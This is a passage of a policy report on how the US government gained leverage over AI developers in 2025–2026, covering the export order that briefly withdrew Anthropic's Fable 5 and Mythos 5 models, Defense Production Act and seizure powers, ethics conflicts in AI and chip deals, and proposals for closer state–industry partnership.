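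| Power | Trigger | What officials can order | Speed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Risk that an export will help a restricted user or use | No exports without a license | Immediate | Mainly claims that officials exceeded the law or violated the Constitution |
| Priority order (1950 act) | Need for national defense | Fill this order first | Company normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject | Courts can decide whether the order goes beyond the act |
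| Information demand (1950 act) | Need to administer the act, including studies of an industry | Reports, records, inspections, sworn testimony | Deadline set by officials | Courts, if the company refuses |
| Seizure (1948 law) | Company fails to fill a special order for the armed forces | Government takes over the plant | Immediate after the failure | Courts; the owner must receive fair compensation |

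A supply chain designation like the one the Pentagon used against Anthropic excludes a supplier from government work but does not make it withdraw a product.

### The export order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for cyber defense. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. According to David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

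The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred Anthropic from giving access to Fable or Mythos to any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company's older models stayed available.

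Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of export. These letters take effect without the public notice and comment that new regulations usually require. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called Commerce's use of the letter here the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

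Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to build its own AI. European data centers alone would not have helped, because the order applied to the model wherever it ran.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The legal basis for the order was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyzed the letter after Bloomberg published it. Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to foreign nationals from all countries. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

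Neither provision settles whether someone who gets an answer from a model has received an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably count as a release. But Fable's users never receive the weights, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

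The department could respond that a foreign lab can extract some of Fable's technology through distillation, which means training its own model on a huge number of Fable's answers. The Harvard essay disputes this argument because the rules do not treat giving a foreign national a program's machine-readable code as a release, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original source code from it.

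Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and thought the legal framework was at least plausible. An answer that helps someone build a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks, might itself count as technology under export controls. That would justify blocking such answers, but to justify banning all foreign access, the government would also have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block them. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because the existing controls had not traditionally covered it.

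Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company, asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the court probably has little left to decide. The export control law exempts most of the department's decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency, so a company has to show that officials lacked the legal authority or violated its constitutional rights. Even a strong case could take longer than the 18 days this order lasted.

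### What Anthropic agreed to

The department eased the restrictions in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with stronger safeguards that also blocked harmless requests more often.

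*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

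Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's promises in more detail:

- Government partners will get early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. They can also test the safeguards, with help from Anthropic's technical staff.
- Anthropic will quickly tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
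- It will set up teams for joint research and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard.

The Energy Department's published terms for leasing land at Portsmouth do not guarantee the public any computing time. The Commerce Department got Anthropic to promise some computing time without contributing land or money, though Anthropic did not say how much it would provide or for how long.

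### Security measure or political leverage

Officials said the order was about national security. One told Politico that officials turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

Critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic or seeking leverage over it after the Pentagon dispute. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and said it showed he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including ones from other companies, could do what had alarmed officials. Anthropic had the most to gain from that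 finding, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

Some facts support the official explanation. Anthropic itself had argued that the first Mythos model was too dangerous for a broad release, so officials had reason to take a weakness in the safeguards seriously. Two weeks after the order, the government also asked OpenAI, which had far better relations with the administration, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Hostility to Anthropic therefore cannot explain the whole policy, though it could explain why officials acted so abruptly. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The article added that the government's already bad relationship with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or hostility.

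Anthropic did not object to the power itself. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

### Voluntary testing and the June 2 executive order

The government could already examine new models under voluntary agreements with developers, which let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test them before release. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), and it had worked with Anthropic for nearly two years. The tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The government did not disclose the terms or what it would do about a bad result, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in late June the White House was still pressing Meta to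 sign.

President Trump added a second layer of review with an executive order on June 2. He had canceled a signing event in May because he feared an earlier version would slow American companies down, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a process with these steps:

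1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", which get the model early, in part to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

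The order states that nothing in this process authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release. An analysis on Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed a permit system without a law to support it. Companies keep control of their release dates, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*. There is no penalty for staying out, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that doing so may put companies at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.

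GPT-5.6 was an early test of how voluntary government requests were. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI had not received an order, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused a request. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

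For this reason, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, made much the same argument in June. A developer can legally ignore the framework. But if officials respond with an export letter, the company loses sales immediately and may wait months for a judge, so the threat works even if the letter would eventually fail in court.

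### How the framework has worked since August

Agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, and the White House briefed selected companies on August 4. It decided not to publish the text, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and uninvited companies did not know what it contained. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably resemble the testing already under way.

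In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the review framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House had largely left out developers of open-source models. The text was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that remained unanswered, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

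The government can have good reasons to classify the tests, since an attacker could learn from them which abilities worry it most. Those reasons don't apply to the deadlines, the criteria for choosing trusted partners, or a developer's options if it disagrees with a decision. While these are secret, outsiders cannot check whether the government treats competing companies alike.

### The Defense Production Act

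Congress passed the Defense Production Act at the start of the Korean War and must periodically renew most of it. Its best-known power is the priority order, which requires a company to fill a government order before its other customers' orders. Under the act, the company does not owe damages if this makes it break other contracts.

The Defense Production Act's power to prioritize orders suits physical goods. If a national laboratory and a cloud company were both waiting for the same transformers, officials could move the laboratory to the front of the queue. In March 2020, President Trump used the act to order General Motors to accept and prioritize contracts for ventilators. The company was already preparing to make them with a specialist manufacturer, so the order mostly reinforced a project it had chosen.

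The act is harder to apply to a model. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the act to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer that refuses its regular terms of sale. The Pentagon could have argued that it wanted the existing model with fewer conditions. Anthropic could have answered that the conditions were part of its regular terms, and that removing the refusals built into Claude would mean training a new product. No court has settled the question, because Hegseth chose the supply chain designation instead.

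Officials could use the power to demand information to learn more about what developers are doing. In October 2023, President Biden used this power to require companies to report on training runs that used more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. A president can create or end such a requirement quickly, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

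### Seizure and the steel case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills hours before a planned strike. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the government 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, 55 days after the seizure.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that only an act of Congress or the Constitution could give Truman the power to take the mills, and that neither did. In 1947, Congress had considered allowing such seizures to settle strikes and had decided against it. The Defense Production Act included a procedure for taking property at the time, but the government had avoided it as too slow and cumbersome. Congress let that part of the act expire in 1953.

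The standard test comes from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. An order to seize OpenAI that cited only national security would probably fail. The June export letter had a stronger legal basis because it cited a statute, but it would lose that advantage if a court found that using a model is not an export.

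Congress can still authorize a seizure after *Youngstown*, provided the owner receives fair compensation. The 1948 law already does so for plants that fail to fill certain orders for the armed forces. It covers "articles or materials", and it is unclear whether a court would apply those words to an AI model. Seizing a data center also would not force the researchers to stay, and without them the government could run the current model but would struggle to train the next one.

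### Stopping work and steering it

Stopping a model is much easier to order and check than directing the work, because anyone can see whether the model is still available. An order to make a model safe would leave the same gaps as a contract to do so, and officials would need people inside the company to notice problems and change the instructions. At Hanford, the Army could change its instructions as the work went on because it owned the plant, paid the bills and had officers on site.

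A shutdown can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. The June order took Mythos 5 away from organizations that were using it for cyber defense. Rozenshtein warned that the order might also bar the foreign researchers at Anthropic who were needed to fix the problem. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government lacks proportionate remedies and so resorts to emergency controls and private pressure. A negotiated right can be more precise. For example, the public body overseeing a European gigafactory will be able to reject one agreement with a foreign customer while the rest of the site keeps running.

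The government obtained early access to Anthropic's future models by using its power to stop an existing one. The export rules alone would not have given it this access. But the published commitments are promises by the company and depend partly on the threat of another shutdown. If a court ruled that using a model remotely is not an export, Commerce would lose most of its means of enforcing those commitments.

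## Favoritism and conflicts of interest in government-brokered deals

American officials have negotiated most of their AI deals in private, with one company at a time. They have wide discretion, since no law specified how large a share of Intel the Commerce Department should ask for, or which developer the Energy Department should choose at Portsmouth. Few companies can build a gigawatt campus or train a frontier model, so an official can nearly always give a respectable reason for picking a friend's company, and there may be no losing bid to compare with the deal. Many terms stay secret, including how the government chooses the trusted partners that get new models early. The sums are so large that a fee of 0.1% on the $33.3 billion planned for the Portsmouth gas plant would be $33 million.

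An official has a conflict of interest when they have a private stake in a public decision, even if they decide fairly. Favoritism means treating someone better than the merits justify, and it can come from friendship or politics without any payment. Neither is necessarily a crime, because a conviction requires proof of every element listed in a particular statute.

### What US law forbids

The main criminal statute, Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code, bars executive branch officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a contract, application or other "particular matter" in which they know they have a financial interest. The rule applies when the matter would have a direct and predictable effect on that interest, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016). The interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner or a prospective employer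 count as the official's own.

An official who owns $200,000 of shares in a cloud company may not approve that company's lease of federal land, or even advise a colleague on it. But the official may generally work on a policy that affects a large and varied group, because such a policy is not legally a "particular matter." A plan to open public land to data centers falls between these two cases.

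An official with a conflict can sell the asset, stay out of the matter (recusal) or ask for a waiver. The person who appointed the official can grant a waiver after deciding that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's work. Agencies must release waivers, but only on request. In March 2026 a senior Interior Department official received a partial waiver to work on ranching issues that could benefit her family, according to documents obtained through a records request (Richards and Bogardus 2026, *Interior official with ties to lithium mine granted ‘rare’ ethics waiver*).

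The government can also hire "special government employees" for up to 130 days a year. They can usually keep their outside jobs, though Section 208 still covers them, according to OpenJurist's *18 USC 208*.

The president and vice president are exempt from Section 208. They must still disclose their finances, and the Constitution forbids federal officeholders to accept payments from foreign governments without Congress's consent. Bribery is a separate crime that requires proof of an exchange, such as money for an official act. Since 2024, former presidents have had at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for official acts.

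Competition rules could limit favoritism without anyone having to prove a motive. Federal agencies must normally let all qualified companies bid for a contract, and a losing bidder can protest. But these rules cover only purchases, which the Intel shares, the Portsmouth lease and the export licenses for Nvidia's chips were not. The Pentagon's prototype agreements are also largely exempt.

### Burgum's investments and public land

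Interior Secretary Doug Burgum leads the push to put data centers on public land, and much of his wealth is in Arthur Ventures, an investment firm he co-founded. Olalde (2026), in *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands*, reported for the news organization ProPublica that AI companies account for $18.1 million to $64.4 million of his holdings there. The range is wide because disclosure forms don't require exact values. The advocacy group Save Our Parks produced the estimate by classifying companies based on their marketing materials, and software companies now have a strong incentive to advertise themselves as AI companies.

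Burgum's ethics agreement, published by the Office of Government Ethics (2025), required him to sell his shares in Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple within 90 days of confirmation. He could keep the Arthur Ventures funds because the department decided that his recusal from matters affecting them would not substantially limit his work. Burgum (2025) later reported two further purchases in those funds, each worth between $100,001 and $250,000. Investors in such funds often have to contribute money they pledged years earlier, so these purchases may not have been new decisions.

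Burgum met representatives of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet more than 20 times between January and November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Burgum AI Investments and Data Centers on Public Land* (2026), which summarizes the ProPublica investigation. Ethics experts told ProPublica that his investments appeared acceptable under the criminal statute. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington pointed to separate, noncriminal rules under which officials should avoid even the appearance of a conflict. Richard Painter, who was President George W. Bush's chief ethics lawyer, said the Bush administration would have required recusal.

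The Interior Department called any suggestion that Burgum's investments drive his decisions "false and completely unsupported". Burgum described his ethics as "clean as a whistle" and said he had invested in software companies before they turned to AI (Olalde, 2026, *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands*). In April 2026, the department's ethics official certified that a later transaction report (Burgum, 2026) complied with the law.

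The criminal case against him looks weak, because it would be hard to trace how one data center lease in Nevada affects a software start-up in his portfolio. But he does appear to have a conflict of interest, since he is promoting an entire industry in which he has a large stake.

Steve Pearce directs the Bureau of Land Management, which is reviewing applications for about 15 data centers. Bot Mutiny reports that he is invested in Titan Development, a real estate company that has managed land purchases for data centers, and that he did not promise to sell that investment. The agency says he complies with all ethics requirements. He would have to recuse himself from decisions on any particular permit that stood to benefit Titan.

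### Emirati money, World Liberty and the chip agreement

The case with the largest sums involves the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company. Donald Trump and his sons launched the company in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, who soon became Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. The main Emirati figure is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. He chairs the AI company G42 and controls MGX, the investment firm that helped fund Stargate.

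| Date | Emirati money | US decision |
|---|---|---|
| January 16, 2025 | Company linked to Tahnoon agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million | |
| January 21, 2025 | MGX named among Stargate's first equity funders | Trump announces Stargate |
| Early May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will use its digital currency for a $2 billion deal | |
| May 13–14, 2025 | | Commerce withdraws a rule limiting chip exports; preliminary agreement gives the UAE about 500,000 advanced chips a year |
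| November 19, 2025 | | Commerce approves 35,000 Nvidia chips for G42 |

The dates come mainly from *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Democratic minority on the Senate Banking Committee. The first deal reportedly paid at least $187 million up front to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to Witkoff's. It stayed secret for a year, so when Trump presented Stargate at the White House, the public didn't know that his family had signed it five days earlier with a company linked to the man who controls one of Stargate's funders.

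MGX paid for its $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, with World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant always to be worth one dollar. Some news reports describe the $2 billion as an investment in World Liberty, but the company benefits indirectly, by holding the dollars behind the tokens and keeping the interest. At 4%, $2 billion earns $80 million a year, and the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of it. That income lasts only as long as Binance or someone else keeps the tokens instead of redeeming them.

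Critics allege that the UAE was paying for access to chips. The New York Times interviewed more than 75 people about the chip and crypto deals and found that the deals were intertwined and worried even some administration staff, according to World Trade Scanner's *Abu Dhabi Gets Nvidia Chips while Trump Co Lands $2bn Crypto Investment*. But the Times presented no direct evidence that anyone had explicitly traded one deal for the other, as Alaska Native News' *‘Incredible Corruption’* acknowledges.

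The Democrats' report lists ten American decisions that helped the UAE, but the list is weaker evidence of favoritism than its length suggests. Withdrawing the chip rule helped many countries, and the Democrats did not look for decisions that went against the UAE. Officials also approved the sales because they wanted Gulf states to build AI on American technology instead of Chinese technology. The November license is stronger evidence because it allowed the sale of chips worth over $1 billion to a company that Tahnoon chairs, despite concern among national security officials that China might gain access to them.

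World Liberty told Fortune (2026) that any link between its deal and the chip decisions was "100% false". Trump said he didn't know about the sale and that his family was handling the business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026). The White House says there is no conflict because Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. KEYT reported that White House counsel David Warrington told CNN that Witkoff had divested from World Liberty. Warrington also told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Witkoff takes no part in matters that could affect his finances.

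A trust run by the president's children keeps him out of daily management, but he still profits from the family's businesses. Trump's disclosure shows that he made roughly $1.4 billion from cryptocurrency ventures in 2025, according to a senators' letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The family's business relationship with Tahnoon has also continued. In August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that he and other investors had taken 49% of the family's planned bank, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026). The White House again denied any conflict of interest.

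### The Sacks waivers

David Sacks helped negotiate the UAE chip agreement as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He was a special government employee and kept working at his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. In 2025 the White House counsel gave him two waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, he and Craft had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency-related investments, of which $85 million was his. In the AI waiver, the counsel reasoned that Sacks had sold or was selling most of his AI holdings and that the rest were too small to affect his judgment.

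The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His public filings left out the value of his remaining stakes, so it is unclear how much he could gain. Two Democratic senators also alleged that Craft receives money from Emirati investors, according to Digital Money Box's *Democratic Senators Demand Investigation Into Trump Officials Over UAE Crypto Deal*. Sacks's spokeswoman replied that he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money.

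Sacks's waivers made his participation lawful, provided that he had fully disclosed his interests and stayed within the waivers' terms, but they did not remove his conflict of interest. Warrington, who signed them, worked for the president who wanted Sacks in the job.

### The Lutnick family's data center business

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used to run the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, which controls the property company Newmark. After joining the cabinet, he moved his ownership into trusts for his children, and two of his sons now lead Cantor. Newmark arranges sales and loans for data centers, including a $7.1 billion construction loan in 2025 for the second phase of Abilene, the first Stargate site.

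Lutnick has been involved in many of the government's AI deals. He took the Intel stake on the government's behalf, chairs the committee that picks projects for Japan to fund, and set the terms on which Anthropic's models returned. Democrats have questioned whether such decisions enrich his family. The Commerce Department says he has complied with his ethics agreement, including its recusal requirements.

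The law is more lenient here than many people would expect, because Section 208 does not treat an adult child's interests as a parent's own. A separate impartiality rule covers close relatives, but mainly when a relative or their company is a party to the matter. A data center boom benefits Newmark even if Lutnick does nothing specifically for the company.

### Investigations without findings

Most of the official record consists of requests for others to investigate. In September 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Elissa Slotkin asked the inspectors general of the Commerce and State departments to examine the UAE deals, according to CryptoSlate's *Democratic Senators demand probe of Trump officials over WLFI UAE deal*. In February 2026, House Democrats asked the Treasury to investigate World Liberty, according to *Rep. Gregory W. Meeks Leads Probe into Trump Family’s $500 Million Deal*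 (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2026). In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), five senior Democrats asked the Republican chairs of their committees to hold hearings. These requests are not findings, and Democrats, as the minority party, generally cannot force witnesses to testify.

Inspectors general can investigate without a committee's permission, but their independence is in doubt. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. In August 2026, Democrats were asking whether the Interior Department's inspector general could be trusted to investigate possible violations of records laws there (Stevenson, 2026, *Democrats warn Interior not to shred official documents*).

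In October 2026, a shareholder in Circle, which issues a competing stablecoin, sued Trump and World Liberty over the World Liberty deals, alleging that they profited in violation of the Constitution (Henderson, 2026, *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*). World Liberty says it follows all US laws. The shareholder must first show a personal injury that a court can remedy, which is difficult for someone who only owns part of a competitor. In 2021, after Trump had left office, the Supreme Court ended two similar cases from his first term as moot, without deciding whether he had broken the Constitution's rules on payments.

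### What political connections are worth

Favoritism is easier to measure in programs that involve hundreds or thousands of similar decisions. Between 2018 and 2020, American companies could request exemptions from tariffs on Chinese goods. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Veljko Fotak and three colleagues examined 7,015 requests from listed companies, of which officials approved about 15%. After accounting for other differences between the companies, they estimated that donations to Republicans raised the chance of approval to roughly one in five, and donations to Democrats lowered it to roughly one in ten. Companies choose whom to support, so the study cannot completely rule out other explanations. But the opposite effects for the two parties make it unlikely that donors simply wrote better applications.

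In 2019 the Commerce Department's inspector general warned of possible improper influence in a related program, which handled requests for exemptions from steel and aluminum tariffs. Department officials had held unrecorded discussions with companies that opposed exemption requests.

Government investment in banks during the 2008 financial crisis is a closer comparison to the Intel stake. Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura found in *The Politics of Government Investment* that politically connected banks were more likely to receive money than similar unconnected banks. The investments in connected banks also performed worse. They should have performed better if officials had favored those banks because of superior information about them.

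Connections to officials can be valuable without any improper exchange. When news broke in November 2008 that Timothy Geithner would be nominated as Treasury secretary, shares in financial companies with ties to him rose about 12% more than expected over ten trading days, according to Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times*. Investors may have expected that, in a crisis, Geithner would rely on people he knew.

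Nobody can run the same tests on frontier AI, because there are perhaps a few dozen large deals, each different, and the best-connected companies may also be the only ones able to do the work. The research therefore can't show that any particular AI deal was unfair, but it does show that American officials have favored connected companies even in programs with written criteria and many applicants, and most AI deals have neither. China's Big Fund also gave a few people wide discretion, and corruption investigations followed.

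### The defense, and the dollar-a-year men

Supporters of brokered deals argue that open competition is too slow. Delay is expensive for a data center, and competitions to run the national laboratories occupy the laboratories' leaders for about two years. The government also needs people who understand chips and data center finance, and most of them have money in the industry. Selling all their holdings can be impractical because stakes in private companies are hard to sell. Federal law lets officials postpone the capital gains tax on the assets they can sell.

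Recusal works well for a narrow conflict, such as shares in one company, but badly for an adviser with stakes across an industry. If Sacks had stayed out of everything that affected his AI investments, he could hardly have done his job.

The United States faced the same problem in the Second World War. Federal agencies recruited company executives for a dollar a year, and the companies kept paying their salaries. The Senate's Truman Committee, created in March 1941 to investigate defense spending, objected to the practice because it thought even honest executives would naturally see problems as their industries did. In an early case, the committee blamed an aluminum shortage partly on defense officials who had accepted assurances from Alcoa, the dominant producer, that there would be enough.

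Donald Nelson, who took charge of war production in January 1942, told the committee that he could not hire the experts he needed on government salaries. Truman still disliked the arrangement but let Nelson keep it. The committee continued investigating, and in 1943 it exposed faked tests of steel plate at a US Steel subsidiary and defective aircraft engines at a Curtiss-Wright plant.

The Truman Committee had advantages that today's critics lack. Truman belonged to the president's party, members of both parties usually signed the committee's reports, and it could compel testimony. But it had no power over projects it could not examine, such as Hanford, which Truman agreed not to investigate.

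### Which safeguards work

Disclosure is the most common safeguard, and reporters learned much of what they know about Burgum's investments from it. But it does not make advice honest. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who did not have to, and their listeners did not discount the advice enough. Students estimating the value of coins are in a very different position from a cabinet secretary, but the result is a reason not to assume that disclosure solves the problem.

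Evidence on competition is mixed. In a study of Italian public works, Decio Coviello and colleagues found that giving officials more discretion over whom to invite made repeat winners more common but did not worsen the results. Some officials may have been rewarding firms for good work. Still, outsiders have nothing to compare with the winner's terms at Portsmouth, and a losing bid would give them that.

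Independent audits have the strongest evidence behind them. Village road projects in Indonesia normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. When Benjamin Olken told randomly chosen villages that the government would certainly audit their projects, missing spending fell by about eight percentage points. In Brazil, where the government chose towns for audits by lottery, Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan estimated that being audited reduced a town's later corruption by 8%, mainly because officials feared legal consequences.

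Both studies concern local governments, whose officials could not dismiss the auditors. An American president can remove an inspector general, and the judge who found the 2025 dismissals unlawful did not reinstate the inspectors general. The Government Accountability Office is better protected because it works for Congress, but it can only recommend changes.

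## Proposals for a closer partnership

The US government has gained much of its influence over AI companies through individual disputes. Several writers have proposed more settled arrangements that would bring the companies closer to the state without a full takeover. Most of these proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people are paid for.

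| Design | Who owns the company and models | Who votes | Who can inspect or halt the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft nationalization | Private companies | Mostly private shareholders | US government, through a growing set of rules and orders |
| Open global investment | Shareholders around the world | Shareholders, with more votes for some classes | Host government; possibly foreign states acting together |
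| Multinational AGI project | Companies stay private; the project owns the models | Countries, with 52% for the US | Project's board; founding countries, through kill switches |
| US-led allied partnership | Companies stay private; ownership of models left open | Nobody formally; Washington decides | US government; allies can only object or leave |
| Operation Warp Speed for AI | Private companies | Private shareholders | Government tests progress but gains no new power to halt it |

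### The soft nationalization forecast

In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) predicted, but did not recommend, that the US government would tighten its control step by step as AI became more important to national security. They listed thirteen groups of measures, ranging from monitoring a lab's daily work to buying its shares. They expected full nationalization only as a last resort, partly because companies such as Microsoft and Google were each worth over $1 trillion and had built frontier AI into the rest of their business. They thought the government would prefer the softer measures, which would meet its security needs with fewer legal and political difficulties. Officials could impose many of these measures, leaving the companies less choice.

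As the forecast predicted, the US government has become more involved in the industry since 2025. It has bought a stake in Intel, tested models before release and used export law to withdraw two of them, though the leading labs have stayed private. The Cairo Review predicts that government control will grow in three stages. The government would first learn what the labs are doing, then require its permission for some training and releases, and finally bring the labs into classified work.

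Events have been less orderly than either account suggests. Trump canceled Biden's reporting rules in January 2025, so officials lost a formal source of information well before they began blocking releases. The Pentagon pushed Anthropic out of classified work it was already doing. The forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because almost any government action short of seizure can count as soft nationalization.

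One objection is that officials who came to fear AI far more capable than people would take over the labs despite the legal and financial obstacles. Cheng and Katzke answer that control does not require ownership. A government could control military and cyber uses while leaving most commercial uses alone, and would probably try this for several years before going further. The June 2026 export order supports the point about ownership, but officials have not yet been frightened enough to test the rest of the argument.

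### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes keeping AGI development in ordinary corporations and letting people, pension funds and governments anywhere buy shares, with a possible limit of 20% for any one country. The host government, probably the US, could still block a product or halt development until a company met safety standards, but it would promise not to nationalize the company or impose special punitive taxes. Since new regulations take time, Bostrom thinks the government might also need its own representatives inside the company, or a board that monitors it continuously.

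He expects companies to accept this because it is close to what they have now. Governments would not have to pay for the project or negotiate a treaty first. Foreign governments would get a share of the profits and some votes, and wealthy and powerful shareholders in many countries would have a personal reason to defend the company's property rights.

Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than an American national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person owns everything. He puts worldwide share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. If every American had an equal stake in AGI and nobody else had any, the figure would be about 0.96.

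This comparison is of little use for judging control, because Bostrom allows shares with different voting rights. His illustration has three classes, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Suppose a company issued 900 million shares of the first class, 90 million of the second and 10 million of the third. The third class would be 1% of the shares but carry 10 billion of the 11.8 billion votes, or 85%. Bostrom would like votes spread widely, but he also suggests that founders might receive high-vote shares.

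The strongest objection is that a government would be tempted to seize such a valuable company. Bostrom agrees that an AGI company might be more vulnerable than a defense contractor, because it could make enormous profits while employing few people and putting many others out of work. He suggests several defenses, including keeping some data centers and model weights abroad. Foreign governments could also hold keys to the American data centers, which would run only while enough countries kept sending signed messages. If nine countries held keys and the data centers needed messages from four, any six countries could shut them down by withholding theirs.

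In a revised version, Bostrom adds a legal argument. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts. A treaty gives them less protection because Congress can override it with a later law. He concedes that property rights have failed too, as in 1935, when the Supreme Court upheld the government's cancellation of contract clauses that promised payment in gold.

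These defenses protect ownership better than control. The June 2026 export order took no shares from Anthropic's investors, but it kept the company from selling its two newest models. Bostrom deliberately leaves the host government this kind of power, so foreign investors would still depend on American officials to use it fairly. The digital keys would give other countries some leverage, which is why Washington is unlikely to allow them.

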